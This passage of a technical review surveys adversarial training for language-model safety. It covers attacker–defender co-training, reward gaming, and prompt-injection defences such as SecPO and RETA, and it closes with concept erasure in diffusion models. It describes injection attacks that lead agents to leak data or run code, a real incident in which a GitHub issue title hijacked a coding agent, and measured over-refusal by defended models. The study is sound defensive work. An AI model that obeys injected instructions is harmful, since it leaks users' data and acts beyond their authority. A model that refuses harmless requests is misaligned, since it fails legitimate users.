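Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so an untrained attacker and an untrained defender are poorly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first. When they skipped this step, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the finished defender 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% when they included it. The three runs without it varied so much (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) that the size of the effect is uncertain.

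The next table compares AdvGRPO with two earlier co-training methods on the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, and AdvGame trains two models on preferences between answers. The first four columns give attack success rates in percent, and the next two give the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the defender answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | WildGuardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | MMLU |
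|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 | 99.2 | 73.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 73.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 73.3 |

AdvGame is much safer on WildJailbreak and Do Anything Now, two collections of disguised requests, while AdvGRPO answers far more XSTest prompts. The larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless requests. All four safety tests are static, although the method is meant to withstand adaptive attackers.

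### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used co-training on a far larger scale. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an attacker model built mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI also counts "direct" injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Training started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

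They made the scenarios from ordinary agent tasks, such as browsing the web, reading email and calendars, calling a developer's functions and writing code. In each scenario, the attacker can edit something an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of a web page or the body of an email. The attacker's goals include leaking simulated private data and running untrusted code. Some scenarios use images and others are jailbreaks, but GPT-Red has had less training on both, and on multi-turn attacks.

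The main difference from a round of AdvGRPO is that the attacker can test a draft on the defender, see the result and revise the draft before submitting a final version. Only the final version counts, and automated checks give it zero reward if it breaks the scenario's rules. Otherwise, the attacker earns its reward by achieving the malicious goal. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn that reward by refusing to do anything.

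In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to look for each one's weakness. When an early version trained against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. They report, without giving figures, that this attacker was better against the defender it had trained on, worse against unfamiliar ones and more likely to repeat itself.

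The comparison with fixed attackers comes from a smaller experiment on direct injections. One defender trained against a fixed attacker model, another against a fixed attacker that could test and revise its drafts, and a third against an attacker that learned alongside it. The third defender became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the most direct evidence that co-training works better than training against a good fixed attacker, but Wallace and colleagues show the result only as curves, for one small setting.

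GPT-Red found more working injections than human testers had in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three attack goals against an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

OpenAI says it has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. Final resistance on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which OpenAI says prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests.

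Other results were stronger. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded on average, although an attacker who can keep trying may succeed more often. None of the human attacks saved from the competition worked, after a person corrected one grading mistake. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in one difficult class of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

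All these figures are OpenAI's own. The competition entries come closest to an outside check because members of the public wrote them, but OpenAI ran and graded the test, and saved attacks don't adapt to the model being tested. The comparison with GPT-5.1 can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution because the two models differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues say they measure over-refusal but report no figures for it, so the effect on users with legitimate requests is unknown.

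### Rewards that the attacker can game

An attacker paid only for avoiding refusals can take a shortcut. It can rewrite a harmful request into a harmless one, which the defender answers, and collect the reward without having found a weakness. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, block this by multiplying two scores:

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}},\qquad S_{\text{bypass}}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

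Here $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing its answer is. A separate judge assigns $I_{\text{intent}}$, which measures how far the answer fulfils the original request. All the scores run from 0 to 1. Because the reward multiplies the bypass and intent scores, a harmless rewrite with a bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0 gets a reward of 0, whereas averaging the two would give it 0.45.

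The remedy depends on the judge scoring accurately. On 100 examples, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average score from three human raters, all co-authors of the paper. AdvGRPO also multiplies its ratings, and it gives the attacker's prompt a score of zero when the attacker itself seems to be answering the harmful request. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's training rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content.

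### Over-refusal

The defender can also take a shortcut by refusing every request. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove that this strategy is optimal if the game scores only safety and refusing is always safe. The attacker can't gain by changing its strategy, so co-training can get stuck there. Co-training therefore needs something that discourages blanket refusal, as CAT needed its retain set.

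CHASE tries to balance them in two stages. In the first, GRPO trains the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites from the attacker. Complying earns 0, and refusing earns between 0.55 and 1, depending on the quality of the refusal. The defender nearly always refuses the plain requests and nearly always complies with the rewrites, so GRPO has little difference within each group to learn from. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none.

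The second stage makes those occasional refusals consistent. The software samples many answers to each rewrite and keeps the best refusal. If none of the answers is a refusal, another model writes one. The defender then trains on these refusals, along with ordinary questions and helpful answers.

After one cycle, the average StrongREJECT score across five kinds of unfamiliar attack fell from 0.479 to 0.272 (43.2%). The score is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after every refusal, had some of the smallest reductions, at 20% and 28% on the two test sets. Translated requests from one of the sets scored higher after training, though their scores had started very low. When Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with PAIR's attacks instead of those from their own attacker, the average reduction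 was only 28.6%, which is good evidence that the learned attacks were better training material.

Over-refusal remained a serious problem. The defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the safe requests in XSTest and 8% of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues had left harmless requests out of the first stage. They expected the model to stay helpful because its original weights were frozen and only a small set of added weights was being trained. The scores suggest freezing the original weights was not enough to keep the model helpful.

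They point out that the refusals cluster on fiction and role-play, which are also the disguises their attacker came to use most, and count this partly as a strength. For novelists using the model, it is probably a drawback. The refusals also don't look inevitable. AdvGRPO's attacker relied heavily on fiction too, yet its defenders answered about 94% to 96% of XSTest. The two methods started from different models, but the most likely reason for the difference is that AdvGRPO rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests throughout training.

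### Loss of attacker diversity

GRPO rewards any attack that succeeds, so once the attacker has one reliable method, training doesn't push it to find another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker put nearly every request into the same kind of fictional frame. They suspect this is why 24% to 26% of the Do Anything Now prompts, which disguise requests in other ways, still worked against their defender.

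Two remedies acted on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. A bonus for higher entropy raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The bonus was also hard to tune, and a slightly larger one made the attacker incoherent. The other remedy rebalanced the updates to keep entropy steady, but changed neither the distance nor the success rate. Both remedies mostly varied the wording and left the underlying strategies largely unchanged.

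Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing over time in three co-training runs. An encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, and $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates. Diversity retention is then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as before training. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66. By the end it had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, which is 37% to 39% below its level before training. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so an operator watching only the success rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

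The loss of diversity is probably somewhat smaller than these figures. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts score as more alike even when they come from an untrained attacker. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by 28% to 32%. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that diversity had dropped below the study's threshold, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

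The study had no run with a frozen defender, so it can't show whether co-training causes the narrowing. OpenAI's experience with attacker-only training suggests that reinforcement learning can cause the narrowing without co-training. Training against several defenders is the most promising remedy so far, although OpenAI's evidence for it comes from early experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones, but they haven't tested it.

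### Updating the model or training a guardrail

The same contest can train a separate filter instead of the model itself. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its attacker is a growing pool of strategies rather than a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The software collects strategies, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that work often enough on a test model. Because the pool is an explicit list, it can keep old strategies that an attacker model might lose during retraining.

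In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts until the guard misclassifies them or the attempts run out. The guard then trains on the disguised prompts and the originals, with the correct labels. If the attacker disguised only harmful prompts, the guard would learn to treat any elaborate framing as a sign of an attack, much as CHASE's defender did with fiction.

Qi and colleagues report that the guard catches 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average over nine benchmarks and passes nearly all the prompts in six harmless collections. On two over-refusal benchmarks, it also did better than the other guards they tested. They prefer a guard partly because fine-tuning the model for safety can make it less useful. Their attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against the released models from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier methods that train the model itself together with an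 attacker.

CHASE's lower conversation scores support the idea that adversarial training can make a model less useful, but AdvGRPO's defenders lost almost nothing on MMLU, so the damage depends on the training method. DARWIN's guard reads only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looks harmless. Like any filter, it also can't protect a copy of the model that someone else runs.

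### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

A defender that judges each prompt separately can't detect a harmful task spread over several requests that are each harmless alone. The same question may be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful task in another. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the latest request can't be both perfectly safe and helpful in such cases. Letting it see a fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve the problem in general, because the request that reveals the harmful task may have come earlier.

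The proposed theoretical remedy is a running record of whatever matters for safety. With $m$ relevant parts, the record may have to distinguish $2^m$ combinations, though that takes only $m$ bits of memory. Recognising a dangerous combination can be much harder, because if harm follows no pattern, a defender may have to check every subset of the earlier parts.

La Malfa and colleagues tested self-play without building such a record. They trained an attacker and a defender for each of three open models, using small sets of added weights. The table shows the untrained attacker's success rates before and after the defender's training, in percent, with refusals of harmless requests in brackets.

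| Model | Held-out tasks from the training collection | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0 → 7.7 (0.0 → 0.3) | 22.4 → 7.1 (1.9 → 7.6) | 15.4 → 7.3 (1.4 → 6.7) |
| Gemma4-26B | 63.0 → 48.5 (0.0 → 5.8) | 69.9 → 52.5 (0.0 → 5.5) | 42.1 → 36.2 (0.1 → 10.6) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 → 4.6 (0.0 → 5.0) | 6.0 → 2.2 (21.7 → 22.0) | 6.0 → 3.8 (not reported) |

Qwen's defender improved the most, cutting the attack success rate by more than half on all three tests. Gemma's still failed on about half the tasks in two of those tests. DeepSeek's changes on AdvBench and WildJailbreak were statistically significant in only one of six comparisons. Trained attackers would probably succeed more often than these figures show, since training raised the attacker's success rate against the original Gemma from 63.0% to 74.3% on the held-out tasks. Some of the gain also comes from general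 caution. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against Gemma fell by 5.9 percentage points, while its refusals of harmless requests rose by 10.5.

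## Training a language model to ignore injected instructions

To resist prompt injection, a model's response has to depend on who issued an instruction as well as on what the instruction would do. Refusal training is little help because it teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. For example, forwarding an email is ordinary work if the user asks for it, but it leaks data if the instruction came from a stranger's web page.

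Suppose a user asks for a summary of a museum's web page, and someone has hidden a line in the page telling AI systems to write a recipe for onion soup. The model should summarize the page and ignore the hidden line. The recipe is harmless, and the model should write one for a user who wants it, but this user asked only for a summary. Refusing the whole request would also be a failure, since the user has done nothing wrong.

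A model that abandons its task whenever it meets something suspicious can have a low attack success rate while finishing few user tasks under attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of user tasks that the model finishes under attack, and the share it finishes without an attack.

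### Separate channels and simulated injections

A language model reads instructions and data as one sequence, so StruQ (2025) gives untrusted data its own message type. The software that assembles the prompt puts the user's request in one message and the museum page in another. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO* that well-written software stops text in the data message from breaking out of it, although an attacker can still write something that looks like the official boundary.

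The marking has no effect until the model learns what it means. StruQ places simulated injections in the data message and fine-tunes the model to answer the trusted request anyway. SecAlign, also from 2025, adds a wrong answer to each example and trains the model to prefer the right one. Meta-SecAlign, its successor, builds the examples from a public collection of instructions:

1. The software takes one instruction with its data, such as a summary request and a page. This is the clean input $x$.
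2. It takes a second, unrelated instruction and inserts it at the beginning or end of the data, which gives the injected input $x'$.
3. The undefended model answers the clean input. This is the right answer $y$, here the summary.
4. The undefended model answers the inserted instruction by itself. This is the wrong answer $\hat y$, here the recipe.

No person has to label anything. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

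$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x')}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen original model and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The expression in the large brackets is the margin. It grows as the model, compared with the original, gives more probability to the summary and less to the recipe. The loss flattens out as the margin grows, so examples that the model already handles well stop influencing it.

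This works well against fixed attacks. On Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of six attack templates from 98.9% to 2.9% on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with an unrelated instruction in the data. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Later research has tried to explain and close this gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

Sizhe Chen was the lead author of StruQ, SecPO and both versions of SecAlign, and he co-supervised the work on SecOPD, which comes next. Most comparisons between these methods therefore come from one research group testing its own work.

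### Feedback on each token

A model under attack often does both the user's task and the injected one, writing the summary and then the recipe. Peng, Lian and colleagues argue in *SecOPD* (August 2026) that earlier training methods handle these mixed answers badly. DPO's examples contain only entirely right or entirely wrong answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives the mixed answer a single score, which doesn't show the model which part was wrong.

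SecOPD scores every token. The model in training writes an answer to the injected input, and the frozen original reads the same answer as if it were a reply to the clean input. Token $z_t$ then gets the score

$$A_t=\log p_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})-\log p_\theta(z_t\mid x',z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Most of the summary scores near zero, because both models find it likely. If the trained model gives the first word of the recipe a probability of 50%, while the original, which sees only the museum page, gives it 0.1%, the score is about −6.2, and training makes that word less likely. Once the recipe is under way, the original may find its next words plausible too, so most of the correction probably falls on the point where the answer changed course.

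Peng and colleagues compare SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B, and their results on two benchmarks seem to conflict. On SEP, the attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that call tools to handle email, banking and travel, the rates were 4.7% and 5.5%.

The difference comes mainly from the attacks. On SEP, Peng and colleagues used PISmith, which trains a new attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended model and then gets ten tries at each example. On AgentDojo they used one fixed template, which Meta-SecAlign already resisted well, so there was little left to improve. The difference between the two AgentDojo rates, about 45 and 52 successes in 949 attacks, is too small to mean much. These results can't show whether SecOPD's advantage under adaptive attack carries over to agents.

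The 9.0% depended on the attack. Chen and colleagues tested SecOPD on SEP with a genetic search, in which a language model repeatedly recombines and rewrites the best injections so far. This attack succeeded on 86.7% of examples within 800 tries.

SecOPD kept the model's average score on seven benchmarks at 88.1%, the same as without the defence. It trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there. Peng and colleagues warn that this could hinder a detector that checks the model's reasoning for signs of an attack.

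### SecPO and stronger training attacks

Chen and colleagues' SecPO (October 2026) is motivated by a flaw in the DPO formula. DPO measures progress relative to the original model given the injected input, and the original model is easily hijacked. The model being trained can therefore build a large margin over this very poor reference, and the training signal weakens too early.

A better reference would be a model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves like the original. Nobody has such a model, but its behaviour on the training examples is easy to work out. Given an injected page, it would respond as if the injection weren't there, and given a clean page, it would respond as the original does. Its answer to $x'$ is therefore the original's answer to $x$, and SecPO minimises

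$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}\right)$$

Only the inputs in the denominators have changed. CAPO's margin for jailbreaks has the same structure, with the attacked input in the numerators and the clean input in the denominators.

The change makes training concentrate on the examples where an injection most shifts the original model's preferences. Suppose an injection shifts the original model's preference toward the recipe by 20 units of log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the SecPO margin is then always 2 lower than the DPO margin. When the DPO margin reaches 5, the example has almost no influence on DPO training, but it has about seven times as much influence on SecPO training. If the injection doesn't shift the original model's preference, the two formulas give the same result.

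SecPO's other change is to train on injections that an attacker has optimised. For each example, the PAIR method runs eight searches of 30 rounds each against the current model, and training uses the best of the 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, which avoided a second search.

They also tried training against an attack on embeddings, which takes less compute and which CAT uses for jailbreaks, but it didn't help. Fixed attacks on SEP then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary DPO training, and some versions badly damaged the model's general ability. However, they inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the text, while CAT shifts the embeddings already there, so CAT's own method might still help against injections.

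The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, that Chen and colleagues reported for Qwen3.6-27B. "Optimised" means training used the saved injections. A dash means they gave no figure for that combination. In the AgentDojo tests, the SecOPD model reasoned before answering, while the other models did not.

| Training | SEP, fixed attacks | SEP, genetic search, 800 tries | SEP, PISmith, 10 tries | AgentDojo, fixed attack | AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 tries |
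|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 26.9 | 81.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 78.8 |
| DPO, optimised | – | 60.9 | 6.5 | – | – |
| SecOPD | – | 86.7 | 9.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SecOPD, optimised | – | 34.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – |
| SecPO, optimised | 1.8 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

Under the genetic search on AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign's rate was 78.8% and SecPO's was 8.8%. Under the same search on SEP, the rates were 93.7% for Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% for SecPO. The paper's introduction instead compares SecPO's 13.3% with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, because it uses each model's worst result over three attacks. The 94.0% comes from PISmith with ten tries.

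Under the genetic search on SEP, better training attacks lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. The saved injections also improved SecOPD, so their benefit doesn't depend on SecPO's formula. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the search ran against the model during training, SecPO's rate was 12.3%. Saved attacks did almost as well on the larger model, which is encouraging for developers who can't run the search during training. However, the two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

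The defence also worked in settings far from its training data, which contained no agent tasks. Chen and colleagues ran 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark of fixed injections in realistic agent tasks. Attacks succeeded against SecPO's model 7.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. No attack succeeded against SecPO's model in a test with instructions written onto images, where attacks with up to 1,600 tries per target had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 77% to 100% of the time. SecPO's model was about as useful as the original model on nine benchmarks.

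The agent result under adaptive attack is imprecise. The genetic search covered only 80 pairs of tasks, so 8.8% means seven successes, and the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. All of Chen and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request to the model, which is itself a small defence. The test attacks were new to the model, but two of the three were searches driven by a language model, like the search used in training.

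Figures from the SecPO and SecOPD papers are hard to compare, even though the papers share authors. One paper reports 2.9% for Meta-SecAlign under fixed attacks on SEP, while the other reports 28.9% with the same base model.

### Checking each action against the user's task

He and colleagues think earlier defences fail because they learn what injections look like. An attacker can always reword an injection, but can't change what the user asked for. Their method, RETA, trains an agent to reason before each tool call. The agent has to point out anything in the latest data meant to redirect it, then confirm that the planned call follows from the user's task. In the museum example, a call to fetch the page's second half would pass this check, but a call to search for soup recipes would not.

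RETA generates its training attacks with a language model trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen, undefended agent. To keep this model from repeating one trick, He and colleagues reward it for variety. Another model describes the strategy behind each attack, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well previously recorded strategies explain the attack. The bonus is 0.75 for a rating of 2 and zero for a rating of 5. Bullwinkel and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for AdvGRPO but hadn't tested it.

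The evidence that the bonus helps is mixed. In a trial run with the bonus, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack fell from 50% to 20% over five phases, while in a run without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. However, the final rates are close, and the run with the bonus had much more room to improve.

The agent then trains on the collected attacks, with separate rewards for resisting the injection, finishing the user's task and reasoning well. On AgentDojo, six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.9% against the trained Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 32.1% for the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8%, 5.0% and 14.2%, respectively.

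Each attack covered only 40 cases, so the lead over Meta-SecAlign on Llama is a difference between 9 and 12 successful attacks in 240 attempts. The attacks also seem fairly weak, since they usually failed against the undefended models even though He and colleagues chose cases known to be vulnerable. RETA's 2.9% is therefore no evidence that it is safer than SecPO.

RETA can also make the agent less useful. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B finished 55.8% of user tasks with RETA and 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign. He and colleagues found that the agent sometimes rejected data it needed because the data came from an untrusted source. In other failures, the agent correctly identified an injection in its reasoning and then followed it anyway. The reward covers the whole run and doesn't check that each action agrees with the reasoning before it. He and colleagues suggest fixing this next.

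### Other sources of training attacks

Three further methods differ mainly in where their training attacks come from. LocalAlign prompts a language model to write them in a single step, with no search. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOCALALIGN* that the wrong answers used to train Meta-SecAlign are often very far from the right ones. For a weather question whose right answer is "True", the injected instruction may lead to "98", which is easy to reject. LocalAlign instead asks for instructions that lead to closer wrong answers, such as "False", and gives more weight to examples whose wrong answers are closest to the right ones. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, adapted attack templates succeeded 9% of the time against LocalAlign, compared with 56% against Meta-SecAlign.

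CoER, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), trains an attacker model alongside the defender, as GPT-Red does. The attacker can inject several times during one task and revise each attempt after seeing what the defender did. Both models train against saved earlier versions of each other, so that the defender still resists old attacks. On Qwen3.5-9B, this training lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%. The rate fell to 0.2% only after the defender also trained on examples of two stronger models completing their tasks safely under attack.

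Co-training still contributed to that result, since the rate was 6.0% when the original model trained on the same examples without it. But the 0.2% rate was measured against an attacker from CoER's own training. Eight attempts by four such attackers raised the rate to 5.0%. In an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, 14.1% succeeded, only slightly below the 15.8% before the final stage.

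Activation consistency training takes its injected instructions from fixed templates, the simplest source. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) pair each clean prompt with an injected copy and train the model to produce matching activations on both. They compare activations only at the last few positions before the answer begins, so the training needs no sample answers and takes no more compute for models that reason at length.

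Results varied widely against an attacker trained on each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when Shah and colleagues used the same prompts to train the model's output instead. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither version resisted the attack well. Training on fixed templates can therefore produce some resistance to adaptive attacks if the training signal is good, but not reliably.

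### Commercial models and deployed agents

Developers have reported both progress and failures. OpenAI's tests, described in the previous section, show a large improvement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. Chen and colleagues cite announcements of substantial progress in 2026 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also describe an attack that Cline, which makes a coding agent, reported in a post-mortem. An attacker opened an issue with a specially written title on the code-hosting site GitHub, and an agent that read the title ran the attacker's code. This happened before an unauthorised software release in February 2026.

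Outside tests show that progress has been uneven and that some recent models remain vulnerable. With 800 tries, the genetic search on AgentDojo succeeded on 100% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 mini, both released in 2025. Among newer models, the rate was 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.5. Other researchers, using different tasks and both automated and human attacks, measured success rates of 14.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.6% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

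Resisting injected instructions can also make a model less useful to its user. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of harmless tasks on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

### Why designers also limit an agent's permissions

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Each success rate applies to a particular attack with a particular budget, and a low rate may not hold against a different attack, as when SecOPD's rose from 9.0% to 86.7%. Even if a low rate holds, many attacks can still succeed. If the AgentDojo cases were typical, an attacker who could make 800 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would succeed on about 88 of them against SecPO.

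The attacks that still succeed are also hard to notice. Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on their model and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 that came from DTaP, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might have seen nothing wrong.

This training leaves some problems unsolved. SecPO and SecOPD assume that trusted text has already been identified, which isn't always true of a forwarded email or a shared document. They also teach the model to disregard instructions in data, but a user may want an agent to work through a to-do list in a file. Deciding when the user's request authorises such instructions remains an open problem. An attacker may also not need an instruction, because false information can lead an agent to choose a harmful action.

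Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from all of these failures. An agent that can read the museum page but can't send email won't leak the user's messages by email, even if it follows the page's injected instructions. Peng and colleagues recommend giving agents only the tools they need, filtering their inputs and monitoring their actions. These precautions matter most for irreversible actions, such as sending private data to a stranger.

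Some designs go further and have the agent plan its steps before it reads any untrusted data, so that the data can't redirect it. He and colleagues point out that this can also deprive the agent of information it needs, since the right next step sometimes depends on what a page contains. The software that enforces the limits can fail too. Chen and colleagues cite several escapes from sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running an agent's code, and conclude that robust models, detectors and sandboxes are all necessary because none is perfectly secure.

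## Adversarial training for diffusion models and GANs

Adversarial training of diffusion models is used mainly to make concept erasure robust to attackers who search for prompts that bring back the erased concept, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or Van Gogh's style. Retraining the model on data without the concept is expensive, and filters on prompts or generated images aren't part of the released weights. Developers therefore erase the concept by editing the trained model.

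### How basic erasure works

Many of the methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight text-to-image model. At each denoising step, such a model normally predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. This pulls the image toward the prompt. ESD fine-tunes a copy of the model to go the other way. For a concept $c$, it trains the new prediction to match a target:

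$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

$\theta_0$ is the frozen original model, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the original model predicts 0.2 for one value of the noise without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept, then with $\eta=1$ the target is −0.1, which is as far below the unprompted prediction as the prediction with the concept is above it. The method needs only the concept's name, not images.

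ESD has two versions (*FlowErase-RL*, 2026). ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which text influences the image, and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits concepts that should disappear regardless of the prompt.

The formula sets the prediction for one prompt. A different prompt gives the network a different embedding, from which it may still be able to draw the concept. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared noise predictions before and after ESD erased nudity. The predictions changed noticeably for a near-synonym but little for three more loosely related words. The erased model still drew nudity for about 20% of the original test prompts, and for about three-quarters after an optimised attack altered them.

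### AdvUnlearn's two-level objective

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put the search for such prompts inside the training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two problems. The attacker looks for an altered prompt $c'$ on which the erased model behaves as the original did on the concept:

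$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c)\big\|^2$$

The search may change only a limited number of tokens, or shift their embeddings by a limited amount. The defender then erases the concept under that prompt while keeping other images as they were:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\tilde c)\big\|^2$$

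Here $\ell_{\text{ESD}}$ is the squared distance from ESD's target, $\tilde c$ is an ordinary prompt from a retain set, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the retain set. The two problems don't reduce to a single min-max formula because their losses differ: the attacker tries to match the original model, while the defender tries to match ESD's target.

The retain set is included because adversarial training without it badly damaged image quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding adversarial training to ESD reduced the rate at which an optimised attack restored nudity from 73.2% to 43.5%. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The FID was 16.7 for the original model, 18.2 after plain ESD and 26.5 after ESD with adversarial training.

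Zhang and colleagues also changed which part of the model to train. Earlier methods mostly edited the denoiser, the network that predicts the noise. They found that AdvUnlearn gave more robustness with less damage when applied to the text encoder, and the hardened encoder can be plugged into other diffusion models. Being able to swap encoders is also a weakness once the weights are public, because the denoiser, which generates the image, hasn't changed.

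### Where the other methods put the attack

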